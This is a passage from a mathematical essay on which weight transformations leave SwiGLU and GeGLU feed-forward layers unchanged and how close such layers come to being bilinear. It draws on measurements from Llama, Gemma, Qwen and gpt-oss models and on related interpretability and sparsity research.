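where φ is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution. Each unit now contributes a bell curve in t whose width is proportional to 1/|gᵢ|. A finite sum of bell curves with different widths can't cancel, because the widest one outlasts the others as t grows. The widths therefore give |gᵢ|, and the heights then give Cᵢx. As with Swish, the signs of the gate rows are visible only in the bilinear part. (The same steps work for Swish, with the slope of the sigmoid in place of the bell curve, so poles are a convenience there and not a necessity.)

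The tanh approximation of GELU in Gemma's checkpoints does have poles, wherever the argument of the tanh equals ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. Solving the resulting cubic equations gives the nearest poles at about g = ±0.63 ± 2.75i, which are 2.83 from zero, compared with π for Swish. The pole argument therefore applies as before.

Exact GELU has no poles and this approximation has infinitely many, although the two differ by less than 0.001 on real inputs. Whether a gate has poles therefore doesn't indicate how strongly it curves. Swish with β = 0.01 is practically a straight line at ordinary pre-activations, but it has poles at ±100iπ, so by this argument it fixes the basis just as exactly as ordinary Swish.

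### Opposite gates and sign flips

Units with equal gate rows are an exception whatever the activation. All the other exceptions follow from the identity

σ(g) − σ(−g) = g

which holds for Swish, for exact GELU and for the tanh approximation. Take a unit with weights (w, u, p) and add a second with weights (−w, −u, p). Writing v = u·x for the first unit's value, the two together contribute

p · [σ(g)·v + σ(−g)·(−v)] = p · g · v

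This is exactly a bilinear unit, because the curved parts of the two gates cancel. Their poles also cancel, so the derivation had to exclude opposite gate rows.

With 2m SwiGLU units arranged in such pairs, one can reproduce any bilinear layer of m units, along with all of its freedom. Four SwiGLU units can compute x₁² + x₂², for example, with gates x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ and values equal to the gates. Four others do the same with (x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and their negatives. At x = (1, 1), the hidden values are:

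| Gates | Hidden values at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, −x₁, x₂, −x₂ | 0.731, 0.269, 0.731, 0.269 | 2 |
| rotated by 45 degrees | 1.609, 0.391, 0, 0 | 2 |

The sums are equal for every input and every angle of rotation, so this layer has no fixed basis even though its gates use Swish. Swapping the gate and value vectors, w and u, also leaves the layer unchanged once again, provided the swap is made in both units of a pair.

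Gates that aren't opposite can give rise to a different exception. Consider two units that write along the same column and together compute

σ(x₁)·x₂ − σ(x₂)·x₁

Their bilinear parts are x₁x₂/2 and −x₁x₂/2, which cancel. One can therefore reverse both gates and leave the values alone:

σ(−x₁)·x₂ − σ(−x₂)·x₁ = σ(x₁)·x₂ − σ(x₂)·x₁

At x = (1, −2), both sides equal −1.22. One unit in the first version is active when x₁ is positive, while its counterpart in the second is active when x₁ is negative. Inspecting the gates would suggest that these units detect opposite things, even though the two layers give the same output for every input.

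In general, flipping the signs of all the gate rows in a set of units leaves the layer unchanged when the units' bilinear functions (w·x)(u·x)p sum to zero for all x. Equivalently, the set's contribution to the symmetric part of the bilinear layer's tensor must be zero. This allows less freedom than opposite pairs do, because the gate rows must all be flipped together or not at all, and each keeps its length and stays on the same line.

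Ordinary GELU layers have a simpler version of these exceptions. Two units with weights (w, p) and (−w, −p) add up to the linear function p·(w·x), so m such pairs can reproduce m linear units, which have no fixed basis. The rule that only reorderings preserve an ordinary GELU layer therefore also holds for almost all weights, but not all.

"Almost all" refers to randomly drawn weights, but training doesn't choose weights at random. If an exact product of two quantities lowers the loss, training could push two units towards an opposite pair. A pair that came close would have nearly the same freedom as a bilinear unit, even though its basis was technically fixed.

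### Rotations in practice

Engineers have run into these limits when rotating the weights of language models. QuaRot and SpinQuant, two methods from 2024, use rotations to make a model easier to quantize (store in low-precision numbers). According to Shirodkar, both use the freedom to rotate weights within each attention head to flatten the distribution of weights. Li and colleagues add that QuaRot rotates the residual stream, which is possible once the normalization step has no separate scale for each coordinate.

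Rotating the residual stream from x to Rx leaves the hidden units of a feed-forward layer unchanged if we rotate every gate and value row in the same way, because w·x and u·x keep their values. The output projection can undo a rotation of the hidden vector itself, but no earlier weight matrix can introduce one, because the hidden vector comes out of an activation and a multiplication. To use a rotated hidden vector, a model has to compute the rotation at run time for every token.

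*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) describes a private inference method intended to disguise as much of the model as possible. A user sends internal vectors to a server that runs most of the model. The user multiplies the vectors by a secret rotation and gives the server weights transformed to match, so the server never handles the original coordinates. For Llama 3.2 1B, the method rotates the residual stream and the attention heads, although the rotary position encoding restricts which rotations of the queries and keys are possible. Inside the SwiGLU layer, the method uses only a secret reordering of the hidden units, because a reordering commutes with both the activation and the multiplication.

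Their choice fits the algebra, but it doesn't use every change that leaves the layer's output the same. They could also have multiplied each value row by a secret nonzero number and divided the matching output column by it.

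## Does the value projection stay free of a basis?

For a single input x, the value projection has no special basis, because the values uᵢ·x go through no nonlinearity of their own. Once x has fixed the activated gates sᵢ, the layer outputs Σ sᵢ·pᵢ·(uᵢ·x). This is linear in the values, so many other sets of value rows uᵢ and output columns pᵢ would give the same result.

But the same value rows apply to every input, while the gates change from one input to the next. If two units have different gates, mixing their values generally changes the output on some inputs. The gate therefore gives the value projection a basis. In each unit, only the scale and sign of u relative to p remain free.

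### Solving for the couplings

Suppose we know the gate rows and want to find everything else. With the coupling Cᵢ = pᵢuᵢᵀ, output coordinate k of the layer is

Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢ[k, j] · σ(wᵢ·x) · xⱼ

The unknown entries of Cᵢ appear only as coefficients, so finding them is a linear regression on the functions σ(wᵢ·x)·xⱼ. The regression has one solution if these functions are linearly independent, meaning that a linear combination of them is zero for every x only if all its coefficients are zero.

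The earlier derivations from poles and bell curves recover each matrix Cᵢ in full, so this holds for Swish and GELU when no two gate rows are equal or opposite.

Without σ, each function becomes (wᵢ·x)·xⱼ, a linear combination of products of two input coordinates. Qwen3-0.6B, a small SwiGLU model, has 1,024 input coordinates and 3,072 hidden units per layer. With linear gates, the regression would have 3,145,728 functions built from only 524,800 distinct products, so it would have infinitely many solutions. Most of these would violate the requirement that each coupling have rank one, so a bilinear layer can still have a fixed basis. With Swish, the solution is unique even without that requirement.

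Opposite gates are again an exception. Because σ(g) − σ(−g) = g, units with gate rows w and −w can together produce (w·x)(v·x), and units with gate rows v and −v can produce the same function. If all four units have the same output column, one can add v to the value row for gate w and subtract it from the value row for gate −w, then subtract w from the value row for gate v and add it to the value row for gate −v, without changing the output. A single opposite pair doesn't have this freedom, because there is no second pair to cancel the change.

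Each coupling still leaves one factor α free, which multiplies u and divides p. In Qwen3-0.6B, this gives each unit one free number for its 2,048 value and output weights. If the gates were constant, we could instead apply any invertible 3,072 × 3,072 matrix to the values.

Shirodkar lists this rescaling among the directions along which the Adam optimizer drifts during training, since moving along them doesn't affect the loss. So the length of a value row in a released model is partly an arbitrary result of training. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* fixes the scale by convention, setting α to √(‖p‖/‖u‖), which makes the new value row and output column equally long and leaves only their common sign undetermined.

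### Two units with the same gate

If two units have the same gate row w, their combined contribution is

σ(w·x) · [p₁(u₁·x) + p₂(u₂·x)] = σ(w·x) · (C₁ + C₂)x

Only the sum of the couplings matters, so we can multiply the pair of values by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix A and the pair of output columns by its inverse.

Suppose the shared gate pre-activation is 2, so that Swish gives 1.762. The values are 3 and 1, and the output columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The units contribute 1.762 · (3, 1). Now let unit 1 carry the sum of the two values and let unit 2 keep its own, so the values become 4 and 1. Changing the second output column to (−1, 1) compensates exactly:

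1.762 · [4·(1, 0) + 1·(−1, 1)] = 1.762 · (3, 1)

This holds for every input because the gate multiplies both values by the same number. The two units form a small linear layer that the gate scales as a whole, and that layer has no privileged basis. The freedom to change basis has four dimensions, compared with two for two units with unrelated gates. For m units behind one gate, it has m² dimensions instead of m.

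If unit 2 instead has a gate pre-activation of 1, its activated gate is Swish(1) = 0.731. The original units then contribute (5.285, 0.731) and the mixed ones contribute (6.315, 0.731). The error of 1.03 is the difference between the two activated gates multiplied by the value of unit 2, so it shrinks to zero as the activated gates become equal.

### Nearly equal gates

We can work out how similar two gates must be before mixing their values does little harm. Take two SwiGLU units whose gate pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1, and whose values are independent of the gates and of each other. Rotate the values by 45 degrees, leave the gates alone, and choose the output columns that best compensate. If inputs are equally spread in all directions, the error relative to the size of the pair's output is:

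| Cosine between the gate rows | Relative error after mixing the values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.999 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.45 | 62% |
| 0 | 70% |

These figures hold for any angle between the two output columns. Even when two gates have a cosine similarity of 0.9, mixing their values changes the output by almost a third. Mixing has little effect only when the gates are nearly identical.

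Replacing Swish with a linear gate, which has no curvature, changes the percentages in this table by at most about one point. Differences between the gates are enough to separate values unrelated to them. The curvature matters because it fixes the gate rows themselves and rules out most swaps of (w·x)(v·x) for (v·x)(w·x).

*Cryptanalytic Extraction* gives some evidence on how similar the gates of a trained model are. As part of its weight-recovery method, it linked any two units of Qwen3-0.6B whose gate directions had an absolute cosine above 0.45. Most of the resulting groups contained a single unit, and the largest contained about 100. The paper calls this "an empirical Qwen property" and doesn't claim it for other models.

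The units in a group of 100 aren't necessarily interchangeable. The groups are chains, so A may be similar to B and B to C while A and C have little in common. The threshold is also low for this purpose, since the table gives an error of 62% at 0.45, not far below the 70% for unrelated gates. Because the cosines are absolute, a group can also include nearly opposite gates, whose values don't mix freely either (the same calculation gives an error of about 65% for exactly opposite gates).

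The method grouped the units using 192 of the 1,024 input coordinates. Unrelated directions in 192 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.07, so a cosine of 0.45 is well beyond chance. But two gate rows that look similar on those coordinates may differ on the rest, so the large groups are only candidates for nearly shared gates. The many single units are better evidence, and they suggest that free mixing of values is rare in this model.

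### What the free sign means

An ordinary ReLU unit can add its output column p but never subtract it, because its activation is never negative. A SwiGLU or GeGLU unit with an open gate adds a multiple of p when its value is positive and subtracts one when its value is negative. Multiplying both the value weights u and the output column p by −1 flips the sign of the value without changing the function, so the choice of sign is arbitrary. A researcher who looks only at the inputs with the highest activations may therefore miss those that make the unit write in the opposite direction.

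Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, accounted for this symmetry in a study of 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The two Gemma models use GeGLU and the others SwiGLU. For every unit, they computed the cosines between its gate row w, value row u and output column p. Flipping the signs of u and p together reverses the signs of cos(w, u) and cos(w, p), so they used only the absolute values of those two. The flip doesn't change the sign of cos(u, p), which carries information.

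Rescaling also leaves that last cosine unchanged. It equals the sum of the diagonal entries of the coupling C divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since the function determines C, it also determines this cosine. If one could mix value rows freely between units, it would be meaningless to ask whether a particular unit writes back what its value row reads.

The study sorted units by these cosines, with 0.5 as the threshold for calling two vectors aligned:

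- In an enrichment unit, u and p point the same way, so the unit strengthens a direction that it reads.
- In a depletion unit they point in opposite ways, so the unit weakens it.
- Either type is "conditional" if the gate row is not aligned with p, so that a separate property of the input switches the unit on.
- A proportional change unit writes along its gate row, by an amount that depends on an unrelated value.
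- An orthogonal output unit writes along neither of the directions it reads.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all units wrote along a direction that they read, rising to 50% in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment units. In all 12 models, the median of cos(u, p) was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. An analysis that starts from the gate would miss this pattern, because it lies in the relation between the value row and the output column.

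Gate and value rows were mostly close to orthogonal. Gerstner and Schütze connect this with what they call double checking, in which a unit tests for one concept in two ways. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A unit that uses one as its gate row and the other as its value row responds most positively when both coordinates are positive, a narrower condition than either test alone.

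Near-orthogonality is weak evidence for this explanation, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Two of the units the paper presents as examples of double checking are not especially orthogonal, with cosines of 0.48 and 0.50 between gate and value row. Another has a cosine of −0.03. The condition is also less narrow with Swish than with ReLU. The unit in the example has an activation of 0.73 at (1, 1), but it also has an activation of +0.27 at (−1, −1), where both tests fail, because the gate and value are both negative and their product is positive.

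Such negative gates can matter in a trained model. The paper describes a depletion unit in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose value row points towards the word "again", while its gate row and output column point away from it. The unit usually works against "again". But in some contexts, such as after the word "once", "again" is a plausible next word and is already weakly present. The gate pre-activation is then slightly negative, so Swish outputs a small negative number. Because the value is positive, the activation is negative, and the unit writes a negative multiple of p, which pushes towards "again". With a ReLU gate, the unit would write nothing in these contexts.

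According to Gerstner and Schütze, this is the first demonstration that negative outputs of Swish can play a crucial role in a transformer. The example shows that the same value can have opposite effects depending on whether the gate is positive or negative. It is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on this, because it concerns one unit, chosen partly for being easy to interpret, and the study did not test the effect of removing the negative part of the gate.

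### Clamps and offsets on the value

Everything so far assumes that the layer uses the value exactly as the linear projection produces it, as the usual implementations do. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the standard SwiGLU and GeGLU functions apply the activation to the gate half of the vector and multiply the result by the unchanged other half.

An exception is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their SwiGLU as "unconventional, including clamping and a residual connection", without giving a formula. The published code does. In Intel's copy, *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py*, each unit computes the following, where b and c are learned biases:

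g = min(w·x + b, L)

v = u·x + c, cut off at −L and L

contribution = p · g · sigmoid(αg) · (v + 1)

Here α is a fixed constant, not the free scale from before. *gpt oss*, a documentation page for the compression tool LLM Compressor, gives the defaults α = 1.702 and L = 7, so the gate is the Swish approximation of GELU with a ceiling. The "residual connection" is the added 1, which makes the unit behave like an ordinary ungated unit when v = 0.

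In gpt-oss, the value row u can still be rescaled or flipped in sign despite the added 1, as long as the cutoff plays no part, because the learned bias c can absorb the change. Multiplying u by k and replacing c with kc + k − 1 multiplies v + 1 by k. Without a bias, the added 1 would fix the row's scale and sign, because doubling u·x doesn't double u·x + 1.

The cutoff does remove some of this freedom. It limits v to between −7 and 7, so v + 1 stays between −6 and 8. If we halved p, v + 1 would have to reach 16 on some inputs, which it can't, so the scale is no longer free. If we flipped the sign of p, v + 1 would need a range from −8 to 6, which the layer can't produce either. The cutoff alone would allow the flip, since its range is symmetric around zero, but adding 1 makes the range asymmetric.

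The cutoff also acts on each value separately, so it gives the value projection a basis that doesn't depend on the gate. Suppose two units share a gate and have values of 5 and 4. A unit carrying their sum would need a value of 9, but the layer would cut it to 7. Mixing units that share a gate, which SwiGLU allows, therefore fails with the cutoff.

| Factor that multiplies the gate | Rescale u | Flip the sign of u | Mix values behind a shared gate |
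|---|---|---|---|
| u·x (standard) | yes | yes | any invertible mixture |
| u·x + 1, no bias | no | no | only if the weights in each mixture sum to 1 |
| u·x + c + 1 | yes | yes | any invertible mixture |
| u·x + c, cut off at ±7 | no | yes | only reorderings and sign flips |
| u·x + c, cut off at ±7, plus 1 (gpt-oss) | no | no | only reorderings |

These entries describe the function on all possible inputs. If a unit's value stays between −3 and 3 on the text the model reads, v + 1 stays between −2 and 4, and one could double v + 1 or flip its sign without passing the cutoff. Such a unit keeps the old freedom in practice, and only units whose values sometimes reach ±7 lose it.

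Google's Gemma 3n also modifies the usual layer, but on the gate side. vLLM's implementation of its sparse layers subtracts a cutoff from the gate pre-activations, sets negative results to zero, and then applies GELU. The value is unchanged, so its scale and sign stay free. But the activated gate can no longer be negative, so a unit in these layers can't reverse its effect as the OLMo unit does.

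## How strongly does the gate act at a given pre-activation size?

A gate can determine a layer's hidden units exactly even when using different units would barely change the output, as with Swish at β = 0.01. The size of that change depends on the size of the gate pre-activations g, and we can calculate it from the formulas for the two gates. The figures below are calculated for single units or small examples with assumed inputs, not measured in trained models. The pre-activation sizes that occur in Llama-family and Gemma models would have to be measured separately.

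### Half a bilinear layer and a remainder

The earlier split of Swish into a linear gate and a remainder r(g) has a counterpart for GELU, because Φ(g) equals ½[1 + erf(g/√2)], where erf is the error function:

Swish(g) = g/2 + (g/2)·tanh(g/2)

GELU(g) = g/2 + (g/2)·erf(g/√2)

The whole layer splits in the same way:

output(x) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ·(wᵢ·x)·(uᵢ·x) + Σᵢ pᵢ·r(wᵢ·x)·(uᵢ·x)

The first sum is half a bilinear layer with the same weights, and the second is everything that the nonlinearity adds.

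Swish and GELU are each a straight line of slope ½ plus a remainder that is the same at g and −g. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) call such functions "even-linear" in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They checked every scalar activation in a standard software library and found that ReLU and softplus are also even-linear with slope ½, while ELU and Mish are not even-linear. ReLU's remainder is |g|/2, which the remainders of Swish and GELU approach when |g| is large.

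As the earlier derivation showed, only the bilinear part depends on the sign of a gate row. Swapping w and u changes only the remainder. In the SwiGLU unit with a gate pre-activation of 2 and a value of 3, the swap leaves the bilinear part at 3p and moves the remainder from 2.28p to 2.72p. Rotating units that share an output column also leaves the bilinear part unchanged. Any change that would preserve a bilinear layer's output therefore affects the gated layer's output only through the remainder.

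### The ratio at a single pre-activation

The ratio of the remainder's size to the bilinear part's size is |tanh(g/2)| for Swish and erf(|g|/√2) for GELU, because the value and the output column cancel.

| \|g\| | Swish | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.997 |

The GELU column gives erf(|g|/√2), which is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within |g| of zero. For a ReLU gate the ratio would be 1 at every size, so a layer with ReLU gates has no range in which it is nearly bilinear.

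The two parts add when g is positive and partly cancel when g is negative. At g = −3, for example, the bilinear part of Swish is −1.5 and the remainder is +1.36, which leaves −0.14. The gate is closed when the remainder cancels nearly all of the bilinear part.

Near zero, the remainder is about g²/4 for Swish and 0.40g² for GELU, so it is 1.6 times as large for GELU. A SwiGLU layer with small gate pre-activations is therefore approximately a bilinear layer scaled by ½ plus a weak cubic term, ¼ Σ p·(w·x)²·(u·x). In this range, the ratio of the remainder to the linear term g/2 is proportional to |g|.

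*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* points out that, in the small-gate limit, the remainder depends on the gate row's length ‖w‖ and the coupling C only through the product ‖w‖²C. In the large-gate limit, it depends only on ‖w‖C, as the bilinear part does. This is why doubling the gate row and halving the value row changes almost nothing when all gates are large.

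GELU approaches the large-gate limit much faster than Swish. According to *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026), the leftover terms shrink exponentially with distance for SwiGLU, but like the tail of a normal distribution for GELU. At |g| = 5, the ratio is 0.987 for Swish and within one millionth of 1 for GELU.

### Averaging over many inputs

A unit's gate takes different values on different inputs. Suppose that g follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that the value v is independent of it. The unit's mean squared contribution is then proportional to the average of σ(g)², which is

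E[σ(g)²] = E[g²]/4 + E[g·r(g)] + E[r(g)²] = s²/4 + E[r(g)²]

The middle term vanishes because g·r(g) has opposite signs at g and −g. The remainder's share of the mean square is therefore

E[r(g)²] / (s²/4 + E[r(g)²])

For small s, the Swish remainder is r(g) ≈ g²/4. Since E[g⁴] = 3s⁴, its mean square is about 3s⁴/16, and its share is about 3s²/4. The same calculation for GELU gives a share of about 6s²/π, or 1.9s². For large s, r(g) approaches |g|/2, which has the same mean square as g/2, so the share approaches one half for both gates.

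| s | Swish | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | 43% | 48% |
| 3 | 47% | 49% |
| very large | 50% | 50% |

The Swish figure for s = 1 agrees with a number published for another purpose. *Exploring Magnitude Preservation and Rotation Modulation in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) gives a root mean square of 0.596 for Swish with standard normal input. Its square is 0.355. The bilinear part contributes 0.25, and the remaining 0.105 is 30% of the total.

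The share depends on the assumption that gate and value are independent. If the value equals the gate, the share at s = 1 rises from 30% to 37%, because the largest gates then also multiply the largest values. The share for a whole layer can also differ, because the contributions of its units may reinforce each other in one part and cancel in the other.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* also uses normal inputs to measure this kind of strength. It proposes a root-mean-square measure of how far GELU is from allowing the rescalings that ReLU allows, with a standard normal input on the grounds that pre-activations are roughly standard normal, especially with batch normalization. SwiGLU and GeGLU language models don't normally use batch normalization, so s = 1 is a convenient reference point but may be far from the real spread of pre-activations.

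Part of the remainder is a linear function of x, namely v times the average of r(g), which is positive because r(g) is never negative. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the best linear and quadratic approximations to feed-forward layers, including gated ones, for normally distributed inputs. Its formula gives an average of 0.28 for GELU at s = 1. The linear function accounts for 19% of the unit's mean square, which leaves 22% that no linear or quadratic function of x can match. For Swish, the average is 0.21, the linear function accounts for 12%, and 18% is left.

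Belrose and Rigg also report that quadratic approximations explained more than 95% of the variance in a trained network's outputs. That network classified handwritten digits and used ReLU units without a value projection, so the result is weak evidence about SwiGLU language models.

### Rotating two Swish-gated units

The function x₁² + x₂² is the clearest case of a bilinear layer without a fixed basis. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, uses a sum of squares as a control in training experiments for the same reason. We can see what the gate adds by giving the two units Swish gates:

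Swish(x₁)·x₁ + Swish(x₂)·x₂

and comparing them with the units rotated by 45 degrees:

Swish(a)·a + Swish(b)·b, with a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

| Input | Original units | Rotated units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01050 | 0.01071 | 2% |
| (1, 1) | 1.462 | 1.609 | 10% |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1.609 | 61% |
| (10, 10) | 199.99 | 200.00 | under 0.01% |
| (10, −10) | 100 | 200 | 100% |

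The bilinear parts agree in every row, so the differences come entirely from the remainders.

The relative difference depends on direction as well as size. At inputs of the form (c, c), it peaks at about 10% near c = 1.1 and then fades. At inputs of the form (c, −c), the remainders of the two original units cancel, and the relative difference is exactly tanh(c/√2) for positive c. It is 7% at c = 0.1 and approaches 100% as c grows. At (10, −10), one original unit is open and the other is closed, so the original layer outputs only one of the two squares, 100. In the rotated layer, a is zero and b is about 14.1, so the b unit alone outputs 200, the sum of both squares.

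To get one figure for all directions, let x₁ and x₂ be independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation s. As before, we choose the new output columns that best compensate for the rotation. The error relative to the size of the output is:

| s | Relative error after the rotation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 43% |
| very large | 41% |

With linear gates, every entry would be zero. The same rotation gave an error of 58% in a bilinear layer whose two output columns were perpendicular, so a Swish gate at s = 1 separates two units with the same output column almost as well as perpendicular output columns separate two bilinear units. At s = 0.1, the remainder has less than 1% of the mean square under the earlier assumptions, but the error is still 9% because it scales with the square root of that share.

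### Local and global freedom

Larger gates don't increase the error further, because they restore the bilinear freedom at some inputs. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, describes a layer with ReLU gates as piecewise quadratic. The boundaries w·x = 0 divide the input space into pieces. Within each piece, every open unit contributes a quadratic function of the input, and closed units contribute nothing. Queiruga adds that the gates in SwiGLU and GeGLU also approach g once they are open. *PowLU* (2026) similarly notes that when a unit's gate and value are equal, its output approaches x² for large positive x, and attributes extreme values during training to this growth.

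Inside one such piece, the open units form a bilinear layer with g in place of g/2. Open units that share an output column can be mixed as freely as in any bilinear layer, which is why the original and rotated units agree at (10, 10).

However, the new units' gates must be open too. In the example, x₁, x₂, a and b are all positive only if 0 < x₂ < x₁, which is one eighth of the plane. At (20, 10), both versions give about 500. At (10, 20), both original units are still open, but b is about −7.1, so the second rotated unit is closed and the rotated layer gives only 450. In another eighth of the plane, all four gates are closed and both versions give close to zero. In the remaining three quarters, the outputs differ however large the inputs are.

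The freedom that large gates restore is therefore local. Other units can compute the same function on one piece of the input space, but a different piece generally needs a different choice of units. Only the original set describes the function on all inputs. If the data stay within one piece, however, the layer's behaviour on those data can't be used to distinguish the open units from their mixtures.

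Small gates give a different kind of approximate freedom, one that holds in every direction because all gates, positive or negative, stay on the nearly straight part of the curve. The cubic term limits how accurate the approximation is.

The gate separates units most strongly on data that switch them on and off. A ratio near 1 in the table indicates a strongly privileged hidden basis if g is sometimes 3 and sometimes −3. But if g is always near 3, the remainder is close to +g/2 on every input, so it doubles the bilinear part and leaves the unit almost bilinear.

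### Gates with a nonzero mean

The inputs to a layer may have a nonzero average, so a unit's gate can vary around some mean m instead of zero. Expanding the activation function around that mean gives

σ(g) ≈ σ(m) + σ′(m)(g − m) + ½σ″(m)(g − m)²

The first two terms are a straight line in g. Multiplied by the value, they give a linear function of x plus a bilinear one, whose weight is now the slope σ′(m) instead of ½. The third term is the first departure from bilinearity. If g has standard deviation s, this term varies by an amount proportional to σ″(m)s², while the straight line varies by σ′(m)s. For small s, the relative departure is therefore proportional to σ″(m)s/σ′(m).

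The curvatures are

Swish″(g) = ¼ sech²(g/2)·[2 − g·tanh(g/2)]

GELU″(g) = (2 − g²)·φ(g)

where sech² is 1 − tanh² and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Both are largest at zero, where Swish has a curvature of 0.50 and GELU 0.80. For Swish, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) locates the point of zero curvature at |g| ≈ 2.40. For GELU, the derivatives in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) put it at √2, or about 1.41. Beyond these points the curvature is slightly negative, reaching −0.11 for GELU at |g| = 2, and then fades.

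For a spread of 0.5, we can work out what share of the activated gate's variance the best straight line fails to capture:

| Mean of g | Swish | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16% | 9% |
| −1 | 51% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When a gate's pre-activation g varies around 2, the gate is almost perfectly linear, even though the ratio of the remainder to the bilinear part at g = 2 is 0.76 for Swish and 0.95 for GELU. On such inputs, these units have nearly all the freedom of bilinear units.

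The rows for means m and −m have the same curvature, because it comes from the remainder, so the straight line misses by the same absolute amount in both. But their slopes add up to 1, so a gate with a slope near 1 when open has a slope near zero when closed. For GELU with a mean of −1 and a spread of 0.5, Belrose and Rigg's formula gives an average slope of −0.006. This gate is near the bottom of GELU's dip, and nearly all of its small variation comes from curvature.

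A mostly closed unit can also be approximately linear in x because its gate multiplies the value by nearly the same number on every input. For example, if a Swish gate's pre-activation has a mean of −2 and a spread of 0.5, its output has a mean of −0.23 and a standard deviation of only 0.04. If several units have such gates, their values can be mixed almost as freely as if they shared a gate, as long as the inputs keep those gates closed.

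The average size of the gate pre-activations therefore doesn't determine how close a layer is to bilinear. For example, two SwiGLU units can both have a root-mean-square pre-activation of about 2, the first with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The remainder separates the first unit from its mixtures about as strongly as it ever can, while the second unit is bilinear to within about 0.1% of its gate's variance.

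## How close to bilinear do Llama-family and Gemma layers run?

In Llama-family models, most gate pre-activations are negative or small, and the small ones lie where Swish is nearly a straight line. In the small SwiGLU models that researchers measured, however, a few large positive gates produce about half of the hidden vector's squared norm, and Swish is strongly nonlinear at those gates. Many units therefore run close to bilinear on any one token, but the layer as a whole probably doesn't. Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from research on making models faster or cheaper to run, not on bases.

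### Pre-activations, activated gates and hidden products

These researchers look for hidden units that contribute almost nothing on a given token, so that the model can skip them and save computation. For each unit, they can plot the gate pre-activation g, the activated gate σ(g), or the hidden product σ(g)·v, where v = u·x is the value. Papers often plot one of the last two, but only g shows where the unit is on the Swish curve.

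*CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that about 70% of the activated gates in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were smaller than 0.15 in absolute value. Swish is that small when g lies between −0.37 and 0.27, where the remainder is at most 18% of the bilinear part, and also when g is below −2.91, where the remainder cancels at least 90% of the bilinear part. This result could therefore come from a nearly bilinear layer or from one whose gates are mostly shut.

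Hidden products are even harder to interpret because they also depend on the value. A product of about 0.1 could come from a gate pre-activation of 0.18 and a value of 1, or from a gate pre-activation of 3 and a value of 0.035. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) found that the products in Llama-3-8B cluster around zero in a roughly Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal one. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same shape in Qwen3-8B. It also found that keeping only the largest 30% of the products on each token raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models tested.

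An earlier study of LLaMA-2-7B, *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), also took the length of each output column into account. Dropping the 70% of units with the smallest outputs on each token reduced benchmark performance by about 1%. A minority of units clearly accounts for most of the layer's effect on any one token, but these results don't show whether the gate or the value made the other units' outputs small.

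### Measured gate pre-activations

*Mixture-of-Channels* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) plots the inputs to Swish in several layers of LLaMA-2 and finds that about 70% are negative. It concludes that about 70% of the activated gates are close to zero, but a negative input can still give an output that isn't close to zero. At g = −0.5, Swish gives −0.19, more than half the size of the 0.31 it gives at g = 0.5.

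The share of negative gates also doesn't show how large they are. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) replaced the Swish gates in the original Llama 7B with ReLU and trained the model on another 30 billion tokens. Afterwards, 62% of the hidden values were zero, because a ReLU gate is zero whenever g is negative. They estimated from the distribution of g that 95% of its values were below 1. They report that the distribution hardly changed during the extra training, so both figures should roughly describe the original model too.

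The distribution may not always be so stable. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (*Stochastic activations*, 2025) trained models with Swish-gated layers from scratch, loosely based on Llama 3. When they switched one of them to ReLU for the last 5% of training, 80% of its gates ended up at zero. A model that kept Swish had fewer strongly negative pre-activations, so 80% is probably too high an estimate for Swish models.

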